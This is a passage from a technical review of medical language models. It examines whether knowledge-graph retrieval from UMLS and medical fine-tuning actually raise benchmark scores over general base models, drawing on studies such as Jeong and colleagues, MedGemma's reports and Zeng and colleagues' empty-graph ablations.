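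Llama may also have had a harder version of the test than the encoders did. Klila and colleagues describe its prompt as the question plus the triples, and don't mention the abstract that normally accompanies a PubMedQA question. UMLS is a poor substitute for the abstract, since a database of names and relations rarely contains a particular study's result.

### The ibudilast answer

Klila and colleagues illustrate the benefits of retrieval with a BioASQ question, "Is ibudilast effective for multiple sclerosis?" Llama alone answered no, but with retrieval it answered yes, which BioASQ counts as correct.

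The triples in the prompt connected ibudilast to an entry called "CTRP Terminology", and that entry to multiple sclerosis, through relations meaning that a concept belongs to a subset. CTRP is the US National Cancer Institute's programme for registering clinical trials, and its terminology is a list of terms. The path therefore shows only that the drug and the disease are on the same list, not that the drug treats the disease. The same kind of path would connect ibudilast to any other disease on the list, including ones it can't treat.

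Klila and colleagues present this as reasoning over several links, but the model may have answered "yes" only because the prompt showed some connection between the two terms. This would raise scores on any test where most correct answers are "yes". One could check by asking it about random pairs of drugs and diseases from the list.

The example does support one argument for retrieval. Anyone can read the path and see that it proves nothing, but they couldn't inspect a wrong association in BERTUMLS's weights this way. Still, a visible source helps only if it supports the answer, and the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews often didn't.

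### Where retrieval fails

Small changes in wording can make the search fail. Soman and colleagues compared KG-RAG with Cypher-RAG, a method in which the language model writes a database query from the question. On 100 questions about genes and diseases, Cypher-RAG found the right facts for 75% and KG-RAG for 97%. When the names in the questions were changed to lowercase, KG-RAG stayed at 97% and Cypher-RAG fell to 0%, because its queries looked for exact matches and would miss "Hypertension" if the user typed "hypertension". Cypher-RAG also used more than twice as much text per question, since the model has to read a description of the whole graph before it can write a query.

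Even a reliable search can miss concepts when it links the question to the graph, and some questions leave out the concept that matters. For example, the answer to "Which blood disorder can type 2 diabetes lead to?" in the invented graph is anaemia, by way of chronic kidney disease. A search that goes one link out from type 2 diabetes finds kidney disease and metformin but not anaemia. Going two links out would find it, but in a graph with millions of concepts it would also bring in many irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues have a language model work out the types of the concepts first. For a question about which drugs suit a cancer, the path might run from the cancer to a gene to a drug, and the program then searches only along that path. Simpler systems still struggle with complex questions. KG-RAG's average score for finding the right facts fell from 0.67 to 0.40 when questions involved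 two diseases instead of one.

Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong. On Joy and Su's 798 gene questions, it corrected 119 of GPT-4o's answers but turned 49 correct ones wrong. For GPT-4o mini, it corrected 245 and turned 47 wrong. Joy and Su examined the smaller model's failures and found that the relevant fact was usually either missing from the databases or lost among many less specific ones. In one case, the system returned chloramphenicol palmitate, a derivative, instead of the antibiotic chloramphenicol.

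Some kinds of retrieval lowered scores. Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, in which the language model itself calls the US government's genetics databases. On the same gene questions, GPT-4o scored 69.8% on its own and 42.7% or 44.0% with GeneGPT, depending on the version.

Stricter pruning does not work for every type of question. For questions about substances in the body, Joy and Su could discard 90% of the retrieved sentences and keep most of the gain. For questions about which drug acts on a process, discarding more than 40% erased the small gain there was. A developer would have to know the type of question before deciding how much to discard.

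Few of these experiments looked at written answers. An early exception is *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which added UMLS definitions and relations to GPT-3.5's prompt. Physicians compared the model's answers with and without UMLS on 20 questions from members of the public, without knowing which answers were which. For factual accuracy, they preferred the answer with UMLS on eight questions and the answer without it on six, and found no difference on the other six. Yang and colleagues suspect that irrelevant facts were part of the problem, because their program took the first 25 relations for each concept regardless of the question.

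## Do medical models beat the general models they were built from?

The physicians in that last test compared GPT-3.5 with and without facts from UMLS, so no other difference between models could explain their preferences. Isolating the effect of medical training likewise requires comparing a medical model with its own base model. Comparisons with other models can mislead. For example, Meditron-7B beat PMC-LLaMA 7B on MedQA, but it also started from a newer version of Llama.

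### Controls that developers left out

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) ran this control on seven medical language models and two models that also read images. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended it to ten medical language models, questions about clinical notes, and models fine-tuned on each task.

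They also looked at how developers had tested these models at release. Six of the nine releases included a comparison with the base model, while those of OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM did not. The developers of BioMistral and Meditron partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, for example by varying the worked examples but not the format. The other seven teams ignored it. None of the nine tested whether the gains were statistically significant.

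Some comparisons were uneven in other ways. Meditron's developers fine-tuned their 70-billion-weight model on MedMCQA's training questions, then compared it with a Clinical-Camel model that was only prompted.

### Pairs, prompts and one worked interval

The ten medical models in the 2025 study have between 7 and 70 billion weights and started from versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The paper counts 22 text datasets but lists 21. Thirteen test medical knowledge: two versions of MedQA (with four and five options), MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine subjects from MMLU. The other eight use clinical notes and include MedNLI, questions about hospital discharge summaries, four tasks of deciding from a note whether a patient has a certain condition, and two tests of what an abbreviation stands for ("RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis or the right atrium of the heart).

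The study is too broad in describing all ten models as products of continued pretraining. Meditron, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM were trained mainly on papers and guidelines. Med42 was trained largely on medical questions and conversations, and OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed their training text.

Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model separately. They randomly generated ten formats, varying details such as the label before the question and the brackets around the option letters, and added one standard format. They combined these 11 formats with ten sets of three worked examples to make 110 prompts. Each model used the prompt that gave it the highest accuracy on a separate set of up to 500 questions. For models whose developers recommend a format, such as BioMistral, Jeong and colleagues kept that format and varied only the examples. The search was less reliable for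 the MMLU subjects, which have only 11 to 33 questions for choosing a prompt, and many of the 110 prompts must have scored about the same.

To decide whether a difference was real, they used the bootstrap. For a test with 1,273 questions, a program draws 1,273 questions at random with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the difference in accuracy between the two models on that draw and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the interval lies entirely above zero and loses if it lies entirely below zero. Otherwise, the result is a tie.

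Suppose a medical model corrects 120 of its base model's mistakes on MedQA's 1,273 questions but makes 100 new ones. Its net gain is 20 questions, or 1.6 points. The bootstrap standard error is about √220 / 1,273, or 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to +3.9 points, and the result is a tie because the interval includes zero. With 150 corrections and 100 new mistakes, the gain is 3.9 points, the interval runs from about +1.5 to +6.4, and the medical model wins.

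On a small test, a model needs a much larger gain to count as better. The MMLU subject of medical genetics has 100 questions, so a model that corrects 12 mistakes and makes 6 new ones gains 6 points and still ties. Nine of the 13 knowledge datasets are MMLU subjects with 100 to 310 questions, so many ties in the study could hide a real gain of two or three points.

### Wins, ties and losses

The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the medical models. In the right-hand column, the models could answer only with an option letter.

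| Setting | Free answer (win / tie / loss) | Option letters only (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Knowledge, three examples | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

On knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 11 of 89 comparisons and lost 34. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for running so many tests. If all the pairs were equal, chance would produce about two wins and two losses, so chance can't account for most of these results. But most of the wins and losses came from four models. BioMistral had six wins and the larger OpenBioLLM had four, while Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM together had 22 losses.

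Many of the losses also seem to come from the format of the answers. The study counts an answer as wrong if it matches no option or more than one, and BioMedGPT-LM often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When models could answer only with a letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the win rate stayed about the same. This suggests that medical training usually made little difference to what these models knew, but made some of them worse at answering in the required format.

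The three-example results for clinical notes are less certain because they cover only 30 comparisons. Most full notes were too long to fit in the prompt along with examples, so the results include only MedNLI and the two abbreviation tests.

### After fine-tuning on each task

Fine-tuning a medical model and the general model it was built from teaches both the expected answer format, so comparing them afterward is a cleaner test of whether medical training left useful knowledge in the weights. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA, which takes little compute because it freezes a model's weights and trains only small additions to them. They left out the MMLU subjects, which have only five training questions each.

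On knowledge questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons, tied 46.2% and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 points, or about 20 more correct answers on MedQA. Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM, which started from Llama 2, each won three of their four comparisons. Of the two OpenBioLLM models, which started from the newer Llama 3, one won a single comparison and the other won two. This fits the argument that medical text helps most when the base model has learned little medicine, though the evidence comes from only a few models.

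On clinical notes, the medical models tied with the general models in 90.7% of the comparisons after fine-tuning, won 6.7% and lost 2.7%. Medical papers and hospital notes differ greatly in style, so more training on papers may not help a model read notes. Jeong and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights and could give different results.

They suggest that the gains were small because the base models had already trained on similar text. Nearly all the medical models learned mainly from PubMed, and large public collections of training text such as the Pile include PubMed material.

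### How a shared prompt flattered the medical models

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparisons with less careful methods. They chose the best prompt for the medical model and gave the same prompt to its base model. Clinical-Camel's win rate on knowledge questions with three examples rose from 0% to 54.5%, and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%.

On the clinical knowledge questions from MMLU, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel and its base model, Llama 2 70B, had the same instructions and question wording but formatted the word "Question" differently. Clinical-Camel did best when the word was between asterisks with an equals sign after it, while Llama 2 70B did best with hash marks before it and a colon after it.

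Skipping the significance test also inflated the results. On raw accuracy alone, a medical model that was no better than its general model would still come out ahead about half the time by chance. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, won 12.5% of its comparisons with the test and 62.5% without it.

With both shortcuts and no worked examples, the medical language models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. The 2024 version of the study reported a rise from 9.4% to 70.5% on the knowledge questions. These figures show how misleading such a comparison can be, but not how inflated the published results were, because developers who gave every model the same prompt may not have picked the prompt that best suited their own model.

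Recent models are still sensitive to small changes in a question. Warner and colleagues ran their multiple-choice tests three times, twice with the options in a random order. On a small benchmark called M-ARC, the best and worst scores of xAI's Grok 4 differed by 11 points, compared with 2 points when they repeated the test without changing the order. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points. Changing the order of the options can therefore shift a score by more than the gains that many developers report from medical training.

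### The exceptions

BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost on knowledge questions both with and without examples. It won four of 13 comparisons without examples and six with them, and lost none. Its base model, an early Mistral, was weak, which left more room for improvement, and both models' scores remained low. On clinical notes with three examples, BioMistral lost two of three comparisons.

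These 13 datasets included PubMedQA, on which BioMistral had scored far below its base model in its developers' own tests. BioMistral no longer did worse once Jeong and colleagues had chosen suitable examples for each model, so the earlier gap probably came from the prompt.

Two other models did well on clinical notes. Without worked examples, the first version of Med42 won six of eight comparisons and Clinical-Camel seven, and neither lost any. The largest gains, around 20 points, were in deciding whether a patient had conditions such as diabetes or asthma. Both models started from Llama 2 70B, which had no training in following instructions, and both were trained on material that included conversations. Jeong and colleagues think this training taught the models to give a usable answer, and warn that the models' advantage over the base model may be overstated.

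The results with examples support this explanation for Clinical-Camel, which lost two of its three comparisons and won none. Med42 still won two of its three, so it may have gained more than a better answer format. After fine-tuning, each model tied with its base model on all eight datasets.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the questions in training, which is called contamination. Comparing a medical model with its base does not correct for this if only the medical model saw the questions. Jeong and colleagues therefore left out Med42's results on knowledge questions, because it had trained on data from the same question sets, and Clinical-Camel's results on MedQA. They could not check OpenBioLLM, whose training data are secret, so its four wins on knowledge questions with examples are less convincing than BioMistral's six.

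*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that the original PMC-LLaMA 13B reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens for 18.2% of MedQA items. The figure was 4.35% for Meditron-70B and 3.8% for both Meditron-7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a general model. The paper lists MedQA as a fine-tuning dataset, so these figures probably reflect memorised training questions more than leaked test questions. Learning the training questions is legitimate, but a model that remembers their exact wording may have learned less medicine than its score suggests. General models can have the same problem, as Vals AI warned about MedQA.

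Testing models on new questions can reduce contamination. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to avoid it, proprietary general models scored highest, followed by open general models and then specialised medical models. The ranking doesn't compare each medical model with the general model it was built from, so the medical models may have scored lowest because they were built from older or smaller models.

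### MedGemma and Gemma 3

The main objection to Jeong and colleagues' findings is that the medical models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have found better methods since. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that they tested only questions with a fixed set of answers, and that medical training might help more with tasks such as writing discharge instructions. Doll and colleagues' German models are newer and gained more than 6 points at 7 billion weights, but they learned German as well as medicine.

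MedGemma offers a more direct test. Google built it from its general model Gemma 3, in sizes of 4 and 27 billion weights, and compared each size with its base model. The first four rows of the table give accuracies from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), and the last row comes from Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). MedXpertQA is a harder set of exam-style questions, and EHRNoteQA contains questions about real discharge summaries.

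| Test | Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7 → 64.4 | 74.9 → 87.7 |
| MedMCQA | 45.4 → 55.7 | 62.6 → 74.2 |
| PubMedQA | 68.4 → 73.4 | 73.4 → 76.8 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6 → 14.2 | 15.7 → 25.7 |
| EHRNoteQA | 78.0 → 79.4 | 90.3 → 90.7 |

The gains on MedQA and MedMCQA are far larger than any average gain in Jeong and colleagues' study, and too large to be chance. They show that practice on exam questions raises exam scores, but they are not evidence for biomedical pretraining. Google added no medical text when it continued pretraining the 4B model, because Gemma 3's original pretraining text was already broad and very large, and it did not continue pretraining the 27B text model at all. Instead, it trained MedGemma to imitate a larger general model's answers to the training questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and other sets, and to about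 200,000 new questions modelled on them. The training questions included 9,275 from MedQA and 182,806 from MedMCQA.

MedXpertQA better tests whether the training taught medicine more generally, because Google used none of its questions in training. The smaller model gained 2.6 points on it, and the larger model gained 10. The 2.6-point gain is small, but with 2,450 questions its confidence interval would lie above zero even if the smaller model and the general model it was built from had never answered the same question correctly.

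Some of the larger model's gains come from how Google tested it. In the 2025 report, its scores on the standard exam sets relied on test-time scaling, which uses extra computation for each answer, but the table doesn't mark Gemma 3's scores as doing so. In the 2026 report, a version of MedGemma 27B that also reads images scored 85.3% on MedQA, 70.2% on MedMCQA and 21.8% on MedXpertQA. Those scores would still be 10.4, 7.6 and 6.1 points above Gemma 3's.

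Google also adjusted the prompts by hand for its own models. It gave general models a line such as "You are a helpful medical assistant", which could improve their scores, but did not search for the best prompt for each model as Jeong and colleagues did. MedGemma always gave its most probable answer, while the other models ran at their default setting, which usually adds some randomness. These differences could more easily explain a small gain, such as the larger model's 3.4 points on PubMedQA, than the smaller model's 13.7-point gain on MedQA.

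MedGemma did no better than its base models on some text tests, although the 2025 report claims it did better on all of them. The 4B model scored 70.8% in college biology, compared with 77.8% for its base model, and the 27B model's score in clinical knowledge stayed at 86.0%. Training on medicine also made the models worse at other subjects. On MMLU Pro, a harder general test, the 4B model's score fell from 43.6% to 39.1% and the 27B model's from 67.5% to 60.2%.

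On clinical notes, the results match Jeong and colleagues' findings. MedGemma answered more of EHRNoteQA's 962 questions correctly than Gemma 3 did, by 13 questions at 4B and 4 at 27B, but neither difference is probably statistically significant. The gap was also small on a test with synthetic patient records, where MedGemma 27B scored 86.3% and Gemma 3 scored 84.2%. Google then trained MedGemma on that task and raised its score to 93.6%. The report gives no score for a Gemma 3 model with the same extra training, so MedGemma's earlier medical training may not have contributed to the improvement.

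### Other comparisons from 2026

Warner and colleagues independently tested MedGemma and several other recent medical models. They compared models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beats the others across the benchmarks. They also wrote a grading program that accepts correct answers in unexpected formats, which removes some of the penalty that medical models received in Jeong and colleagues' study.

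By this measure, MedGemma 4B scored 0.378 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.321, while MedGemma 27B scored 0.502 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.461. MedGemma did better on most of the benchmarks. Warner and colleagues also report that AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion weights, scored 0.552, up from its base model's 0.517. But their table of unusually strong and weak models gives 0.489 and 0.487 for the two models, which would be almost no gain.

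Medical models from the Chinese company Baichuan had mixed results. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, by 0.552 to 0.500, but M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.598 on the benchmarks with checkable answers, just below the 0.603 of its base model, a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family. On open-ended tasks, M3 beat its base by 0.568 to 0.516. Medical training may therefore help more with written answers than with multiple-choice questions, as Jeong and colleagues thought possible, though other language models graded the written answers.

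Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 on diagnosis. They gave the models 1,089 published case reports with images, revealing the details of each case step by step. Two language models scored each diagnosis from 0 (wrong) to 2 (completely correct). MedGemma 4B averaged 0.485 and Gemma 3 4B 0.435, but each was completely correct in only 2.48% of cases. At 27B, the averages were 0.606 and 0.591, and MedGemma got nine more cases completely right. It had no advantage in radiology, which supplied 62% of the cases. MedGemma 4B's largest gain over Gemma 3 4B was in kidney disease, which had only 29 cases.

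### When the next general model arrives

A medical model can beat its base model and still be a poor choice, because general models improve quickly. Warner and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B, a general model newer than Baichuan-M2's base model, slightly outscored Baichuan-M2 on questions with checkable answers, though Baichuan-M2 did better on open-ended tasks.

A newer general model also overtook MedGemma on medical text. In Google's 2026 comparison, Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model released about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 76.8% on MedQA. MedGemma 1.5, the newer medical model of the same size, scored 69.1%. On EHRNoteQA, Qwen3 VL 4B scored 90.6%, about the same as the 27B MedGemma, and MedGemma 1.5 scored 80.4%. MedGemma 1.5 still beat Qwen3 VL 4B on every medical image task that Google ran on both. This fits with how Google trained both generations of MedGemma, since most of the new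 medical material in their continued pretraining was images with accompanying text.

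## Does the knowledge graph itself raise the score?

Comparing a medical model with its base model measures the combined effect of everything its developers changed. Systems that consult a knowledge graph allow a stricter comparison, because a researcher can replace the graph with an empty one and keep everything else the same. Zeng and colleagues did this in October 2026 as part of their review of 25 studies, from 2020 to 2025, that put UMLS into language models. Most gains in those studies were small, and the team wanted to know whether they came from UMLS or from the many other design choices. This was hard to determine from the published studies, because only 11 of the 25 came with code, and the reviewers could trace every step from the database to the answer in only six of those.

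### What UMLS holds and what the studies used

The main part of UMLS is a set of 23 linked tables. Six of them describe its 3.49 million concepts, giving their names, definitions, relations to one another, places in hierarchies, semantic types (broad categories such as "Disease or Syndrome"), and other attributes. The relations have 1,037 different labels.

In 22 of the 25 studies, the researchers turned UMLS into triples, and nearly all of them used only the names and relations. Many also kept only one or two of the source vocabularies, which loses the main benefit of merging them. A drug's dose may be in one vocabulary and its pharmacological class in another, so a graph made from only one of them cannot connect the two. The graphs ranged from about 7,000 to 2.53 million concepts.

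UMLS also changes twice a year. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) added five vocabularies between the November 2025 and May 2026 releases, and the May release has 3.53 million concepts (NLM, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026). In 84% of the studies, the researchers did not report which release they used. The other four studies used four different releases, with 3.4 to 4.7 million concepts. Two systems can therefore score differently because their developers gave them different facts, and a reader would have no way to know.

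Klila and colleagues, whose paper appeared after the period the review covers, did better by naming their UMLS release (2024AA) and including definitions and semantic types. But only 287,972 of their 3.39 million concepts, about 8%, had an English definition, so UMLS offers fewer definitions than its size suggests.

### One exam question on its way through the graph

*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren et al., 2021) introduced the system that later researchers most often tried to beat. It combines an encoder, which reads the question, with a graph neural network, which reads a small part of the graph. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut et al., 2022) mixes the two more thoroughly. For medical questions, both use a graph with 9,958 concepts and 44,561 links, built from the Disease Database (one of the vocabularies in UMLS) and DrugBank (a database of drugs).

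Zhang and colleagues include a MedQA question that seems ideal for a knowledge graph. A 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. His forearm has wasted muscles and weak reflexes, while his leg is stiff and has an abnormal reflex. The question asks which is most likely associated with the cause: the immune-system gene variant HLA-B8 or HLA-DR2, or a mutation in the gene SOD1 or SMN1. The man's signs together suggest amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases. A graph could link the symptoms to ALS and ALS to SOD1.

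The program processes each of the four question-option pairs separately. It first links entities in the question and the option to the graph. Zeng and colleagues inspected the files that QA-GNN's developers released and found that this step fails for 3.3% of MedQA's test questions but for 58.8% of the answer options. GreaseLM has almost the same failure rates. Questions are long and full of medical terms, while an option may be a few words with no context. In the example, the options name genes, which a graph of diseases and drugs may not contain. If "SOD1" doesn't match anything in the graph, the chain that leads to it cannot form.

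The software then inserts a dummy concept. If it finds nothing in the question, it uses Serine, an amino acid, and if it finds nothing in the option, it uses Ethanol, which is alcohol. So the program might look for connections between the man's symptoms and alcohol to judge whether he has a SOD1 mutation. If none of the four options matches a concept, all four get the same dummy, and the graph offers little to tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues report that no paper in the review discloses such substitutions. That is slightly unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who mention in an appendix that 5% of MedQA examples yield no concept and get a blank dummy, but don't report how often the answer option alone yields no concept.

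Next, the program expands the graph by adding every concept that lies between two of the linked ones. This gives about 298 concepts per pair. The same procedure on a larger graph, the full 2025 release of UMLS, gives an average of 46,871. To limit the size, the program keeps only the 200 concepts whose names RoBERTa, the general encoder, rates most likely given the question and the option.

After pruning, only about 1.5 concepts per pair come from the answer option, probably mostly because of the linking failures. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a second loss on top of those failures, but according to their appendix, the program scores only the concepts it added during expansion, then keeps the best of them along with the linked concepts.

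Finally, the graph network passes information between neighbouring concepts, and the system combines the result with the encoder's representation of the text to score the option. GreaseLM instead exchanges information between the text and the graph in each of the last three of its 12 layers. In both systems, the encoder can pick an answer from the text alone, so a failure in the graph causes no error message and perhaps no visible drop in accuracy. This may be why the failure went unnoticed.

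A developer can miss fewer of the options by using MetaMap, another linking program, but it adds many wrong concepts. MetaMap left only about 1% of the options without a concept, but it found an average of 116.5 concepts in questions that average 116.6 words, or about one per word. Zeng and colleagues checked its links by hand on the 40 options of ten questions. Only 64 of MetaMap's 180 links (36%) were correct, compared with 57 of 122 (47%) for scispaCy, the linker that most of the reviewed systems use. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy did so for 36.

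### The same systems with an empty graph

To test the graph's contribution, Zeng and colleagues retrained QA-GNN and GreaseLM from the same encoder, SapBERT, with seven versions of the graph. Four came from different UMLS releases between 2020 and 2023. One contained only the vocabularies that need no additional licence, and another only DrugBank and the Disease Database. The seventh was empty apart from the dummy concepts. The researchers trained each combination of model and graph three times with different random seeds and averaged the accuracy on MedQA's test questions.

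| System | Six versions with a graph | Empty graph | Originally published |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 37.5–38.7 | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| GreaseLM | 37.7–39.3 | 36.7 | 38.5 |

For QA-GNN, the graph made almost no difference. Its score with an empty graph varied by about 0.7 points between runs, enough to account for most of the gap between it and any other version. On MedQA's development questions, which are separate from the test questions, QA-GNN scored 38.9% with an empty graph and 38.8% with the 2020 release. The amount of evidence didn't seem to matter either. With only DrugBank and the Disease Database, scispaCy found about one concept per question, compared with 58 to 72 for the full releases, but QA-GNN still scored 38.5%.

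GreaseLM scored lower with an empty graph than with any of the six graphs, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, or 13 to 33 of the 1,273 questions. Its score with the empty graph hardly varied between runs, so the graph probably helps GreaseLM. But this comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because mixing a meaningless graph into the last layers may have made the encoder worse at reading the text. SapBERT alone scored 37.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, half a point more than GreaseLM with an empty graph. GreaseLM's advantage over SapBERT alone is therefore 0.5 to 2.1 points.

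The published gains are about the same size as these fluctuations. QA-GNN beat SapBERT by 0.8 points, or about ten answers, and GreaseLM beat QA-GNN by 0.5 points, or about six. Choosing a different version of the graph moved QA-GNN's score by up to 1.2 points and GreaseLM's by up to 1.6. By the kind of test Jeong and colleagues used for medical models, a net gain of ten answers would be significant only if the two systems differed on no more than about 26 questions. Two systems that each get more than 60% of the answers wrong probably differ on many more.

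The choice of encoder mattered as much as the graph. In Zhang and colleagues' appendix, PubMedBERT scored 38.0% without a graph, the same as SapBERT with QA-GNN. Adding GreaseLM raised PubMedBERT's score to 38.7% and BioBERT's from 34.1% to 34.6%.

### What a graph network might be doing

A graph can raise a score without the model reasoning over its facts. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered graphs until their structure and meaning differed greatly from the originals. Models that used the altered graphs to answer questions and recommend products performed about as well as they had with the originals. If a model does equally well with a graph full of wrong links, its users can't treat the links it relied on as an explanation for its answer.

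In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a possible reason. When they removed parts of QA-GNN and similar systems, they found that the systems could do without the representations of the concepts themselves, and that the types of the links and of the concepts they joined mattered more. They then built a replacement that does little more than add up weighted links. It has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network, but it scored higher on two tests of common sense and elementary science. In the ALS example, a counter like this would favour whichever option had the most links of the right types to the man's symptoms, regardless of what those links meant.

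Neither study used medical questions, and graphs gave larger gains on common-sense questions than on MedQA. On one common-sense test, QA-GNN raised the encoder's accuracy from 68.7% to 73.4%. The findings are therefore a reason for caution about how such systems work, but not direct evidence about medicine. They also suggest a control missing from Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a scrambled graph. GreaseLM did better with any of six UMLS graphs than with none, but only that control could show whether the gain depends on the facts in the graphs being true.

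### Undertested rather than exhausted

Zeng and colleagues argue that researchers have not yet tested UMLS under conditions that would show what it contributes, because so little of it reaches the part of the system that chooses the answer. They recommend reporting the UMLS release, the filters, the linker and how often it fails, the pruning rule and the dummy concepts. They also suggest giving models definitions and semantic types along with names and relations, because a path through a graph, such as the one that connected ibudilast to multiple sclerosis through a list of terms, isn't medical evidence unless the model can tell what the links mean.

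This reading is plausible, but the main experiment only partly supports it. Replacing the small original graph with far larger ones did not raise either system's score much, though the program still pruned these graphs to 200 concepts. The design of the systems may explain this, or MedQA's questions may require judgment more than facts.

To see whether UMLS could help newer models, Zeng and colleagues added facts from it to the prompts of ten generative models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and MedGemma. They compared three formats: the relations around the question's concepts, paths from the question's concepts to those in the answers, and the same paths with definitions and semantic types. The third format worked best for most models on MedQA and MedMCQA, while plain relations worked best for nine of the ten models on PubMedQA. Paths with three or four links worked better than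 shorter ones for the Qwen3.5 models on MedQA.

These results are hard to interpret because the team counted only questions that a model had answered wrongly without UMLS. The measure is a recovery rate, the share of those questions that the model gets right once it has the extra facts. A recovery rate cannot be negative, and it does not include correct answers that the new facts spoil. The change in accuracy is

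Δ = r × w − s × (1 − w)

where *w* is the share of questions the model first got wrong, *r* is the recovery rate, and *s* is the share of its correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 of MedQA's 1,273 questions correctly. If UMLS facts recover 30% of the other 273, the model gains 82 answers. If they also spoil 10% of the 1,000, it loses 100, and its score falls by 18 answers despite the impressive recovery rate.

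On Joy and Su's gene questions, retrieval corrected 49% of GPT-4o's wrong answers. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose by about 9 points instead of 15.

Chance can also produce recoveries. Zeng and colleagues ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to each answer. A question that a model gets right in 60% of attempts will land in the "wrong" group 40% of the time, and asking it again without any new facts would then "recover" it 60% of the time. Measuring the effect of UMLS would require asking those questions again without it, and the team reports no such comparison.

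In a smaller pilot where the models wrote out their reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B recovered 9.1% of its errors with plain relations, 54.5% with paths and 36.4% with paths plus definitions. These percentages match 1, 6 and 4 questions out of 11, so the differences may come from only a few answers. Zeng and colleagues warn that their recovery rates don't show which format is best for overall accuracy.

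### A test that counts every question

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, measured the net effect by scoring every question. They used PrimeKG, the graph behind MedReason, with four of OpenAI's general models. In one condition, a program put triples related to the question into the prompt. In another, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries to find relevant facts and corrected any that failed or returned nothing. They tested these conditions on 150 to 200 MedQA questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its last column gives results for questions about invented drugs and diseases, whose facts no model could have seen in training.

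| Model | No graph | Triples in prompt | Facts from queries | Invented facts, no graph → queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 → 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 → 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 → 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 → 100 |

The graph never changed the MedQA score by more than 3.4 points, and none of the changes was significant. This agrees with the results for QA-GNN, although the models here are far stronger and receive the facts as text. The test is too small to exclude a gain of two or three points. But the queries found something 82% of the time, so empty searches can't explain the lack of improvement. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru think the models had already learned the facts in PrimeKG because it is public. Their pilot also shows how misleading small tests can be. With eight questions, the graph seemed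 to raise the scores of weak models by 25 points and lower those of strong ones by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

On the invented facts, the graph raised accuracy from chance level to almost perfect. The questions asked for facts that were in the graph, so in a similar test a simple lookup program with no language model answered every question correctly. The result shows that models can use a fact they have never seen when it is in the prompt, but not that the fact must come from a graph. In another test with invented facts, putting the original passage in the prompt scored 100%, the same as extracting the fact into a graph first. The graph did halve the number of calls to a language model in that test, because the program could reuse a stored fact for a second question.

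Real new facts fall in between. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models' training. Without the graph, the models answered about 84% correctly, apparently because drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for antibiotics. They failed reliably on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer and whose name doesn't reveal its use. Without the graph, they got it right once in 12 attempts, but the graph supplied the answer. Retrieval therefore seems most useful for facts that are both new and hard to guess, such as a hospital's own rules, though the researchers did not test it on real hospital data.

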